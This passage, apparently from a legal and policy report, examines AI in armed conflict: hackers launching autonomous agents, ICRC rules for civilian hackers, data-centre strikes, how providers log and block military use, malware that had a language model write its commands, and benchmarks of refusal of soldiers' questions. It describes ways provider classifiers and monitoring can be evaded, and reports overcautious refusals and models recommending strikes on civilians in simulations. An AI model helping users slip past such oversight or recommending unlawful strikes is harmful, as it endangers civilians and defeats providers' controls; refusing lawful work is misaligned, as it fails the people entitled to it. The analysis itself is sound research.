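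Saito and colleagues argue that this last hacker meets neither part of the causal test. The agents make many decisions between the launch and the harm, so the harm does not follow in one step. The launch is not an integral part of a larger operation either, because no other people take part and the operation had no definite content when the hacker started it. Under the test, he therefore keeps his protection, as weapons designers and munitions workers do. Saito and colleagues think this result defeats the purpose of the rule, and they propose to measure how much the person fixed in advance.

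| Level | What the person fixes | What the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and every step | Nothing of substance |
| 2 | Target and type of method | The particular technique |
| 3 | Target | The method |
| 4 | A range of possible targets | Which ones to attack, and how |
| 5 | Only an objective | Targets, methods and execution |

They argue that the existing test works well at levels 1 and 2, becomes debatable at levels 3 and 4, and fails at level 5. An order to disrupt the fuel supply at one named base would be level 4, while an order to disrupt fuel supplies across a Russian military network would be level 5 because the system would also choose the bases.

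The obvious objection is the guidance's treatment of mines and booby traps. Melzer regards the causation as direct even though nobody makes a decision when a mine goes off and the person who laid it may be far away. Saito and colleagues answer that the mine carries out a targeting choice that person made when laying it, whereas the agents work out their own plan from what they discover.

That difference is real but smaller than Saito and colleagues suggest. Whoever lays a mine usually did not design its trigger and does not know who will step on it, whereas the hacker chose which organisation to attack. Melzer also treats loading bombs onto an aircraft for a raid as direct participation, even if the crew will select the target only in flight. Saito and colleagues could reply that humans still select the target in that case, but the example shows that a person can participate directly before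 anyone has chosen the target.

The comparison with munitions workers is weaker still. Munitions hurt no one until somebody other than the worker decides to use them, but the hacker makes that decision himself. His launch is an attack with a weapon that plans its own route. "One causal step" describes this badly, but the legal scholar Michael Schmitt complained in 2010 that the phrase was too vague even for traditional cases. Lawyers could revise it without concluding that the hacker is a protected bystander. Saito and colleagues' own scale also supports this view. They place their hacker at level 5, but he named a particular company's network, which looks closer to level 4, where they consider the test workable.

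It is harder to say when his participation ends. By analogy with mines, it ends soon after the launch, although the agents may go on attacking for days. Under that view, shooting him after his participation ends would be unlawful, and it would not stop the agents. On another reading, he participates for as long as the system runs, because he could still stop it. Neither the guidance nor the *Tallinn Manual* settles this.

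Saito and colleagues suggest that a company that hosts agents could log how much each user specified in advance. They concede that hackers of this kind usually run the software on their own machines, and that a determined user could disguise a vague goal as a series of precise requests.

### Rules for civilian hackers

Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's digital minister called for volunteers to join the "IT Army of Ukraine". Its Telegram channel gained about 300,000 subscribers within weeks, and its administrators posted targets that included Russian banks, online pharmacies and food delivery services. Hackers on the other side have attacked Ukrainian and Western sites. In response to this kind of volunteering, the ICRC (2023) published eight rules:

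1. Do not attack civilian objects.
2. Do not use malware that spreads by itself and damages military and civilian systems alike.
3. When attacking a military objective, do everything feasible to limit the effects on civilians.
4. Do not carry out any cyber operation against medical or humanitarian facilities.
5. Do not attack things people need to survive, such as drinking water systems, or sites that could release dangerous forces, such as dams and nuclear plants.
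6. Do not threaten violence in order to terrorise civilians.
7. Do not incite others to violate IHL.
8. Obey these rules even if the enemy does not.

An "attack" here means an operation likely to damage, disable or destroy something, or to hurt someone. Copying a company's emails is not an attack in this sense, but copying an aid group's files still breaks the fourth rule, which covers every kind of operation. Under the seventh rule, hackers should not post technical details that help others attack civilian institutions. A provider could apply much the same standard to what its model explains.

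Some hacker groups announced that they would not comply with the Red Cross rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Red Cross issues rules of engagement for hackers in conflicts*. Their refusal has no legal effect, because the rules restate law that already binds them. The rules contain no general ban on hacking, and IHL does not forbid civilians to attack military computers, although national law often does. But a civilian who attacks them may lose protection from attack. If the enemy captures him, he has no right to prisoner-of-war status and may stand trial as a criminal.

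### Engineers who work with an army

A provider's employees are civilians too, and most of them do work that Melzer would call indirect. Designing software, training a general model and selling it to a ministry all build capacity. Lawyers at Mayer Brown nevertheless warn that an aggressive enemy could argue that some engineers have lost their protection from attack. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) mentions staff who design software for military cyber operations or refine models that identify targets.

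Under the ICRC's test, that case would succeed only if the work belonged to a specific operation. Melzer treats instructing and assisting troops for a particular operation as direct participation, and teaching them general skills as indirect. An engineer who shows officers how to search documents with a model would keep her protection. If she corrected the search that produced the targets for a specific strike while it was being planned, she would probably lose her protection until that work was done. Her location, whether at headquarters or in Seattle, would not matter. Any OpenAI engineers who work alongside combatant commands under the company's Pentagon contract could move from one kind of work to the other within an afternoon.

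The American reading of the law would expose these engineers to more danger than the ICRC's does. If civilians can lose protection by substantially helping an enemy's ability to fight, an Iranian officer could argue that engineers who keep Claude running on a classified network have lost theirs. Melzer thinks contractors join the armed forces in practice if a state gives them a continuous combat role. Few contractors have such a role, but on this view an engineer who did would no longer be a civilian, and the enemy could attack them at any time.

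An employer that sends engineers to a military customer owes them at least a clear account of these distinctions. It can also write into the contract that the engineers will not support live operations, which would protect them better than any explanation. Hickey and colleagues recommend training staff to be careful in public statements. An engineer who boasts online that his model won a battle gives the enemy a reason to think he took part in it. Hickey and colleagues also suggest that companies publish the limits on what they will enable for governments. Such limits can help protect a provider's own employees as well as outsiders.

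### When a data centre becomes a military objective

Buildings can lose protection more easily than people can. The same definition of a military objective applies to a data centre and to the workshop in Kyiv. A building's contribution to military action need not be direct for it to lose protection, and the loss can last as long as the military use does.

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this definition in detail. A cloud company's building becomes a target only if that particular building serves military action or is about to; the company's contract with an army is not enough. Storing intelligence or running AI for current operations would qualify, but holding personnel files on park rangers or having trained a model there before the war would not. On the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

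These rules became urgent on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Hickey and colleagues date the attack to 2 March. Banking and payment services and consumer apps failed across the region. The digital rights group SMEX reports that further Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's Bahrain sites in March and April.

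The damage to Amazon's data centres is clear. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon announced in September that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Other events are less certain. US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, one with reported links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the Guards claimed in July to have hit the hub with cruise missiles, but a claim by the attacker is weak evidence.

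The Guards also threatened companies by name. They told employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometre to evacuate, and said that retaliation would begin on the evening of 1 April. Ynet's *Iran threatens strikes on major US tech companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft* names 18 firms on the list, including Palantir, Nvidia, Tesla and the bank JPMorgan. Quartz reports that the Guards accused American technology and AI companies of designing and tracking targets for assassination. Even if some of them did this, the law requires a judgement about each building, and a warning to evacuate does not make a bank's office a military objective.

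Iran may not have made that judgement about Amazon's sites either. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy forces, but an attacker has to establish that role before firing. The United States relies on Amazon's cloud, but it generally requires contractors to keep its data inside the country or on military premises, and no public evidence shows that any army used the centres Iran hit. If none did, and none was about to, the strikes were unlawful attacks on civilian objects.

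If an army did use them, states disagree about what Iran had to consider. The United States and Israel hold that a building with mixed uses becomes a military objective as a whole, so an attacker can disregard the civilian servers inside. The ICRC wants the attacker to count damage to those servers and to avoid it where feasible. On either view, the attacker need not weigh mere inconvenience, such as customers being unable to see their bank balance, but must weigh foreseeable deaths, such as those of patients when a hospital's system fails.

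Amazon's civilian customers could not choose who shared their building. The legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that an army's decision to mix its work with civilian services may itself raise legal concerns if it makes a strike more likely or more harmful to civilians. A defender's duty of precaution could mean keeping military and civilian work in separate buildings. Rodenhäuser and colleagues ask technology companies to do the same as far as they can.

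Hickey and colleagues object that separating military from civilian systems is often impractical when a government buys an ordinary commercial service. That is plausible for a ministry's email but less so for a contract to run a model in wartime planning, where the parties negotiate the hosting anyway. A provider that rents its servers may have to insist that its cloud partner use a dedicated site. An open-weight model makes separation easier, because an army can run it on its own base, away from the servers that handle the farmer's chatbot and the hospital's records.

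According to Georgia Tech, only four of the thousands of missiles and drones that Iran launched at the UAE and Bahrain struck data centres. But those few hits destroyed some customers' only copies of their data, and they showed that an army will attack commercial computing on suspicion.

### Whether a provider should warn its users

No rule of IHL requires a provider to tell users that they may lose their protection from attack by carrying out an act. Rodenhäuser and colleagues place that responsibility on states, which should inform civilians of the risks and avoid drawing them into the fighting. But a government that wants volunteers has a reason not to warn them, and the model may be the last source a volunteer consults before acting.

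There are sensible arguments against a warning. If one appeared under every answer about drones or maps, people in a war zone would soon stop reading it. The model could also be wrong, since even the ICRC's experts could not agree about homemade weapons. A confident assurance that a maker "remains protected" could keep him in a basement that Russia may lawfully bomb. A badly written warning might also frighten someone out of planning an evacuation, which carries no such legal risk.

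Because of those problems, providers should give fewer and better warnings. A provider could reserve them for conversations in which the user has plainly described an act that qualifies as direct participation in hostilities, such as directing artillery fire or attacking a military network. The model need not establish who the user is. In a sentence or two, it can warn him that if he is a civilian, the enemy may be allowed to attack him while he does this, and that he could be prosecuted if captured. A volunteer who has never heard of direct participation could hardly learn this in time from anyone else. Since the harm to him could be fatal, a provider whose model helps with such an act has a moral duty to include the warning, even though no court would enforce it.

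A volunteer maker who tunes a flight controller probably keeps his protection from attack, but the workshop he does it in probably does not. The most useful warning for him is therefore about where he works.

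## Whether a provider can see and stop a forbidden use

A model can warn a user or refuse a request wherever it runs, because it processes the request. The provider can do more only if it receives information about the user. It receives the whole conversation when the volunteer maker in Kyiv types his question into a chatbot at home, but it may receive nothing when an officer uses its model on a classified network.

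### Seven routes to a user

A model can reach a user at war in at least seven ways. Providers run consumer apps and also sell access through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Some models reach users through cloud companies that resell them, such as Microsoft and Amazon, or through integrators such as Palantir. The times in the table are rough and start when the provider has decided to act. Discovering a reason to act usually takes much longer.

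| Route | What the provider can log | What it can block | How fast it can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | Conversations, payment details, time of use and approximate location | Single requests, or the account | Minutes |
| API | Requests and the developer's identity, but often not the developer's users. Some contracts limit how long it keeps the requests. | Single requests, or the developer's access | Minutes, but this also cuts off the developer's other customers |
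| Reseller or cloud partner | Often only sales and usage totals, because the partner holds the logs | What it trained the model to refuse. Other filters depend on the partner. | Days or weeks, because the partner has to act |
| Integrator's platform | At most the platform's requests, usually without the names of the people behind them | As for an API or cloud partner, depending on who runs the model | Depends on the contract and the host |
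| Classified network | Nothing, in Anthropic's arrangement. OpenAI says it runs its own checks. | What it trained the model to refuse, plus any filters it controls | Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model. OpenAI can end its contract but has not published how quickly. |
| Device in the field | Nothing while the device is offline | What it trained the model to refuse | Not until the device reconnects, and perhaps never |
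| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Nothing reliably, because users can retrain the model | Never |

Anthropic's lawsuit produced the best public evidence on how much these routes differ for a single model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The Pentagon's version, Claude Gov, has only a limited tool that gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the tool cannot intervene.

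Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, so its two red lines were "purely contractual", in the court's words. The Pentagon could have broken either one, and Anthropic would have found out only from an insider or a reporter.

Training is the only safeguard that stays with a model wherever it is used. The D.C. Circuit notes, for example, that Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This works best when the purpose of a request is clear, and it is not clear from a question about a wobbling drone.

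A provider may also learn more from officials' personal accounts than from their official ones. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an anonymous US official who pays for Claude personally and does in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. The official did not describe the work, but anything typed into that account goes to Anthropic's servers, which would not happen if the official asked the same question on a classified network.

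### What OpenAI can verify from the cloud

When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement in February 2026, it criticised other companies for relying mainly on usage policies. The court record shows that Anthropic did so. OpenAI said that running its model only in the cloud, behind its own safety software, would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". It would do part of this checking with classifiers, programs that score how likely a request or an answer is to belong to a forbidden category.

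Suppose a user pastes in 40 pairs of coordinates, each with a short note, and asks the model to rank them by urgency. The coordinates could mark enemy launchers, wounded people waiting for an ambulance, or damaged power stations. The notes may show which, and a classifier that detects "launcher" and "munition" can label the request as targeting with some confidence. But OpenAI's red lines forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, not targeting in general, so whether the use is forbidden depends on what is done with the ranked list. The request and the answer could be identical whether an officer checks each entry before anyone fires, which the red lines allow, or a program sends the list straight to a missile battery, which they forbid.

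The timing and format of requests can also help a provider spot a forbidden use. Requests that arrive every two seconds through the night, in a fixed format, probably come from software rather than a person. That would be a good reason for OpenAI to ask the Pentagon what the software does. It would not prove a breach, since a program that sorts maintenance reports would produce the same pattern.

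Scale makes checking harder. Suppose a network handles a million requests a day, of which 100 cross a red line. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. OpenAI's security-cleared staff would have to read more than 100 permitted requests for every violation they found. They could set the classifier to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more violations.

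The red line on domestic surveillance is hard to enforce for different reasons. The amended contract forbids "deliberate" tracking of Americans, but a classifier has no direct evidence of what an analyst intends, and a phone number or username may not show whether the person is American. Mass surveillance can also consist of thousands of small requests that look harmless separately, so OpenAI would have to compare requests across users and over time to detect it. The company has not said publicly whether it may do this on a classified network.

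OpenAI's most specific argument is that a cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the device itself (the "edge"). This is right for some weapons. A drone that has to find its target while the enemy jams its radio link needs software on board, which is why the captured Russian V2U drones carried their own computers.

But a weapon only has to fly to its target, and the target can be chosen elsewhere. A camera could send images to a data centre, where a model picks an object to attack. Ordinary software could then pass the coordinates to a missile that reaches them by conventional navigation. If nobody approves the choice, the model has directed an autonomous attack from the cloud. Distance doesn't prevent this, since American crews in Nevada have long flown armed drones over other continents by satellite link. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes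 a similar possibility, in which Claude is deployed so that it "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target" and then launches a strike.

A model that runs only in the cloud cannot guide a drone that has lost its connection, and nobody in the field can copy or retrain it. Someone would also have to connect the model to the weapon, and OpenAI's engineers might notice this while helping to link the systems. OpenAI has a better chance of catching a breach than Anthropic had, but it overstates its ability when it says it can verify that none occurs.

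One term that OpenAI announced in March should be much easier to check. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. A provider can usually tell which organisation holds an account, even if it cannot tell why someone there wants 40 places ranked. Limits on who can use a model are therefore easier to enforce than limits on how it is used, though cruder.

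Giving the provider more control also creates more risk for the customer. Judge Katsas worried that a model might shut down in the middle of an operation, though Anthropic had no way to order a shutdown. A company that runs the safety software and can update it during a war is closer to having that power. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted more technical control from OpenAI than it had ever faced from Anthropic, the supplier it excluded.

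### What providers have caught

Providers publish some of their findings in threat reports, which describe accounts they have banned and how the users behaved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included suspected state-sponsored groups, sellers of spyware and state propaganda institutions. The report has separate chapters on conventional weapons development and surveillance, and the surveillance cases include systems built to identify and monitor dissidents.

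Apart from one case of illicit copying, all the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more capable Fable and Mythos classes. This could mean that the safeguards on the stronger models worked, that fewer people had access to those models, or that their misuse went unnoticed. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so readers cannot tell from the report how common any kind of misuse is.

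OpenAI's two most recent reports on Russia concern propaganda. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed institute of experts based in Israel. The institute published a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. The investigation started with AI-generated posts on social media and led to a website with copied and misattributed academic work. The investigators therefore relied on what the users published as well as what they typed into ChatGPT.

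OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian operators controlled a fake research centre in Latin America and mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The centre's local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who they worked for.

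Most of the Russian users' requests were for internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see the users create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These requests gave OpenAI a description of the operation that the propaganda alone would not have provided. The users may have exaggerated their results, since they were reporting to a superior. OpenAI nevertheless rated the operation's impact at Category 5, the highest rating it had ever assigned to a campaign it disrupted.

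None of this establishes that soldiers or a wartime intelligence service ran the accounts. The clearest case of that kind dates from February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts used by a hacking group that Western governments identify as part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The hackers had asked about satellite communications and radar imaging and wanted help with scripts. Microsoft thought the research might relate to Russia's conventional operations in Ukraine.

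An engineering student could have sent the same questions, and Microsoft had been tracking the group's hacking for years, so the companies probably identified the users from what they already knew about the group rather than from the questions. OpenAI later banned accounts that had researched industrial control equipment and that it linked to CyberAv3ngers, hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups used Gemini more than any other government-backed hackers it tracked. One of them, which researchers connect to the Guards' intelligence branch, had used Gemini to study defence experts and organisations and to prepare deceptive emails.

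Hackers and propagandists are easier to catch than most wartime users, because their work leaves traces on victims' computers and on social media, where security companies already look. A soldier who asks about a flight controller leaves no such traces. OpenAI can ban an account in Russia without proving what the user did, because it does not offer its services there. It would need better evidence against a Ukrainian workshop, which is allowed to use ChatGPT but not to develop weapons with it. So a provider can have one rule for both sides in a war and still enforce it mostly against one of them.

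### Malware that queried an open model

In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team described malware called LAMEHUG, which Ukrainian officials had received in emails that appeared to come from a ministry. The team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to the same GRU group. LAMEHUG contained plain-language descriptions of tasks instead of the commands that malware normally carries. It sent these descriptions over the internet to a language model, which wrote the commands. The malware then used them to collect documents and information about the infected computer.

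The malware used a copy of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen through Hugging Face, which lets users run models remotely as well as download them. Alibaba received none of the requests and could not have acted on them. Hugging Face did receive them, as OpenAI or Anthropic would with a closed model, and could block the accounts involved.

A provider has to recognise an account before it can block it, and many of these requests would have looked like those of a technician taking inventory of an office computer. The Ukrainian specialists who examined the malware issued the public warning, so the victims' side knew what the requests were for before the model's developer did. Google later said this was the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation.

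Open-weight models can also be hosted by other companies, which can then log requests and cut off users even though the developer cannot. A developer that wants to limit military misuse after release can therefore still help by telling hosting companies which abuses to watch for and giving them a contact who will respond when they find one.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

A provider may learn little about a forbidden use from its own records. Microsoft, for example, disabled services to Unit 8200 on 25 September 2025, seven weeks after The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on the unit's store of Palestinian phone calls.

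During the review, Microsoft's staff examined financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the unit's data, because the company promises customers not to read their content in investigations of this kind. Staff could confirm that Israel's defence ministry had used AI services and storage in the Netherlands, but they could not hear any recordings or learn what the AI had done with them. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

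That admission also weakens Microsoft's May 2025 statement that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. A company that does not read its customers' data is unlikely to find such evidence unless someone outside the company provides it.

Providers should not read everything, because the same promise protects an aid group that stores interviews with torture survivors on Azure and a hospital that stores its patients' records. But a provider with military customers needs ways to hear from people who know more than it does. It can give employees a safe channel for reporting concerns, take journalists' questions seriously before publication, and answer rights groups. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other organisations wrote to Microsoft privately before publishing their letter that October.

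Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian story, before Microsoft acted, according to a later Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

Microsoft could therefore end its own involvement but not the surveillance. Acting sooner might have made it harder for the intelligence unit to move its data, but it would also have meant disabling the unit's services in wartime on the basis of a newspaper article. The company cut off only particular subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, so the dispute about recorded phone calls did not leave other systems open to attack.

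### The slow removal of Claude

In the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, by contrast, the customer wanted to stop using the product and the supplier offered to help with the move, but the move still took more than seven months. Before the break, an official had conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because competitors "are just behind" in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

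President Trump announced the ban on 27 February 2026, the day before the strikes on Iran began. Two sources told CBS News that US forces used Claude in the opening attack and were still using it afterwards (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the operations in Iran to something else (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). But a Marine Corps colonel told Janes on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven.

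Civilian agencies moved much faster under the same presidential order. The court record shows that the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. These agencies were not conducting a bombing campaign, and fewer other systems depended on Claude.

The Pentagon's 180-day deadline expired at the start of September. On 10 September, with about a tenth of the classified work still to move, Emil Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, later than planned because Claude was built into several systems. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean summary of that report, mentions Maven among the systems that had used Claude.

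It is therefore uncertain whether Claude stayed in Maven past the deadline, as some accounts of the delay imply. Michael was in a position to know, but he had also led the dispute with Anthropic and wanted to show that the military could manage without it. He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Neither he nor the BBC lists when each system changed over. But some part of the Pentagon clearly missed a deadline that its own leaders had set.

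By April, according to news reports in the court record, the NSA had started to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model, even though the NSA is part of the department that had called the company a supply chain risk.

The delay supports the Pentagon's argument about dependence, whatever one thinks of how it treated Anthropic. If Anthropic could have switched Claude off on 28 February, and had done so, officers would have lost a tool in the first hours of a war, with no replacement ready for weeks. Some would have gone back to slower methods, and others might have made hurried decisions with less information. A provider that reserves the right to withdraw from military work should therefore agree on a transition plan before its model goes into service.

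A transition plan would not help a provider that learned of a war crime in progress and needed to stop one unit immediately. Microsoft could disable particular subscriptions because it ran the service and knew which customer held each one. Anthropic had no such control over Claude inside Maven, so it could not have cut off an abusive unit while leaving the model running for the officers who used it to check where civilians lived.

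## Whether refusing or answering does more harm

When a provider cannot see or stop what a user does next, it controls only the model's reply. The model can do harm by refusing someone who has a lawful and urgent need, or by giving an answer that helps someone break the law of war or leads an honest user into a mistake.

Suppose an army medic asks a model how long a tourniquet can safely stay on a leg with a gunshot wound. If the model refuses because the question mentions a gunshot, the medic can easily see that it has refused and ask someone else, which loses half a minute if anyone else is available. If the model gives a wrong figure, the medic may act on it, because a wrong answer usually looks just like a right one.

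How much harm a wrong refusal or a wrong answer does depends on what the user could do without the model. If the volunteer maker in Kyiv can find the same tuning advice on a hobbyists' forum, a refusal delays him by a few minutes and an answer adds almost nothing to his drone. People who want models to refuse less often point to information being available elsewhere, but that reduces the harm of refusing as well as the harm of answering. The difficult requests are those where the user could not easily get the same help elsewhere, because either mistake then does more harm.

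### Soldiers' questions

In early 2026, EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds language models for armed forces, measured how often models refuse soldiers' questions. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues describe the test in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) and believe it is the first of its kind. US Army veterans wrote the 221 questions without help from AI, and their main author had spent 20 years in the special forces. The veterans aimed for questions that soldiers often ask and that a model would probably refuse.

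The company put the questions to 31 public models. A program first searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm unable". If it found one, another language model classified the reply as a refusal if it cited safety or policy, or as a deflection if it offered only generalities or changed the subject. The company separately counted replies that cited a lack of information and blank replies, which probably came from a filter outside the model.

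The word search was needed because a language model used alone had marked many full answers as refusals, apparently when violent content triggered its own safety training. But the search would presumably count a vague reply as an answer if the reply contained none of the listed phrases.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
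| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.9% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Only three of the 31 models answered more than half of the questions. Nine, all from OpenAI or Amazon, answered 5 per cent or fewer. GPT-5.2 was among the most capable models tested, so its low score reflects how OpenAI trained it to respond rather than a lack of ability. A soldier can freely download gpt-oss-120b, but it would have answered very few of his questions. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often when it reasoned before replying.

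These figures don't show how often soldiers meet refusals in ordinary work, because the veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse. The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions. The company had other models write new questions based on the veterans' and kept 1,500 of them. Every public model answered a larger share of these. Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, answered 69.3 per cent of them, compared with 17.5 per cent of the veterans' questions.

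EdgeRunner sells military models, so it gains if customers believe ordinary ones are useless to soldiers. It has not released the veterans' questions, so outsiders cannot judge how many a cautious provider would have good reason to refuse. The test also covered public versions, not Claude Gov, the version the Pentagon had. Newer models have since replaced nearly all the leading ones in the test. The results are still good evidence that two providers can disagree almost completely about the same lawful question.

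The test counts answers without checking whether they are correct, which is its largest gap. A confident answer that gave a soldier the wrong safe distance from an explosive would score better than a refusal.

FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that closed military models should never refuse. They argue that military action is inherently violent, and that soldiers often have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. Both points are true and are good reasons to answer far more of the veterans' questions than GPT-5.2 did. But they only justify answering legitimate questions, and a model that never refuses would also answer illegitimate ones. *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*, published in Tech Policy Press, takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that one need not be a pacifist to think it useful "to instill a resistance to violence in these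 machines".

The law of war permits much violence and forbids some of it, so neither refusing all questions about violence nor answering all of them fits the law. A soldier who wants to recognise a roadside bomb and one who wants to terrorise a village both ask such questions. Refusals mainly restrain people who use hosted models, because those who download a model can train it not to refuse.

### Questions about the rules

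Other researchers found almost no refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the American military's rules, drawn from the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, a Marine Corps text on the rules of engagement, and a regulation on ethics. No model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions, and the models answered between 81 and 95 per cent correctly.

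GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7 per cent of the veterans' questions but none of the questions about rules, of which it got 94.3 per cent right. This is probably because the veterans' questions were about how to do things, while the others were about what is allowed. Johns and colleagues had also checked their questions by hand to keep violent content from setting off safety filters. A provider or customer could therefore make a model look very restrictive or very obliging by choosing the test.

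The few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to concern when soldiers may open fire and how they must treat prisoners. Terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seem to have triggered some of them. These are bad questions to refuse, because a soldier who asks what he owes a prisoner may be about to decide how to treat one, and the rule exists to protect the prisoner. The models also made more mistakes about detainees than about most other subjects.

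A high score on such a test is little evidence of good judgement in a real attack. One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and asks what limits the attack. The right answer restates the rules of proportionality and precaution, which an officer who asks a model for help will usually know already. He wants to know whether 15 deaths would be excessive for this target, which the test does not cover.

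Scores are lower on questions that require legal analysis. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) reports that three leading models got roughly 50 to 57 per cent right on structured problems in human rights law. In one part of the test, they did worst at detecting violations of obligations. Human rights law differs from the law of war, but military lawyers have to do the same kind of analysis.

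### Requests for openly unlawful acts

Models are much better at refusing when a user describes a war crime in plain words. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 requests that would violate the 161 rules on the ICRC's list of customary law, including requests for ways to disguise fighters as civilians and for the tactics that would best terrorise a population into submission. They put each request once to eight models from late 2024 and early 2025, and three other language models voted on whether each reply was a refusal.

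Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all 322 requests for help with acts that the law of war forbids. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet each refused 98.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 95 per cent. Mistral Large had the lowest rate, 88.8 per cent, and gave some kind of answer to the other 36 requests. The models had more difficulty with requests that used technical language or asked for computer code.

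The test counts harmful answers but not refusals of legitimate requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Its requests also state their criminal intent more openly than most criminals would. An officer who wanted to starve a town would more likely ask which roads supply it, and an aid group planning deliveries would ask the same question.

Mavi and colleagues also checked whether the models explained their refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused with an explanation in 80 per cent of cases and OpenAI's o3-mini in 8 per cent. When o3-mini refused, it usually said only that it could not help. The researchers then added a standing instruction that listed acts forbidden by the law of war and human rights law. The share of refusals that came with an explanation rose from 25 to 98 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 8 to 32 per cent for o3-mini. A sentence of explanation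 could stop a young soldier who does not know that the act is a crime. It also shows a lawful user who has phrased a question badly what to change.

### Models that choose targets

A model can refuse to help with a war crime and still recommend one when it plans a war itself. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated air conflicts with GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each simulation, a single model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country picked three actions from a list of 30, ranging from messages and diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

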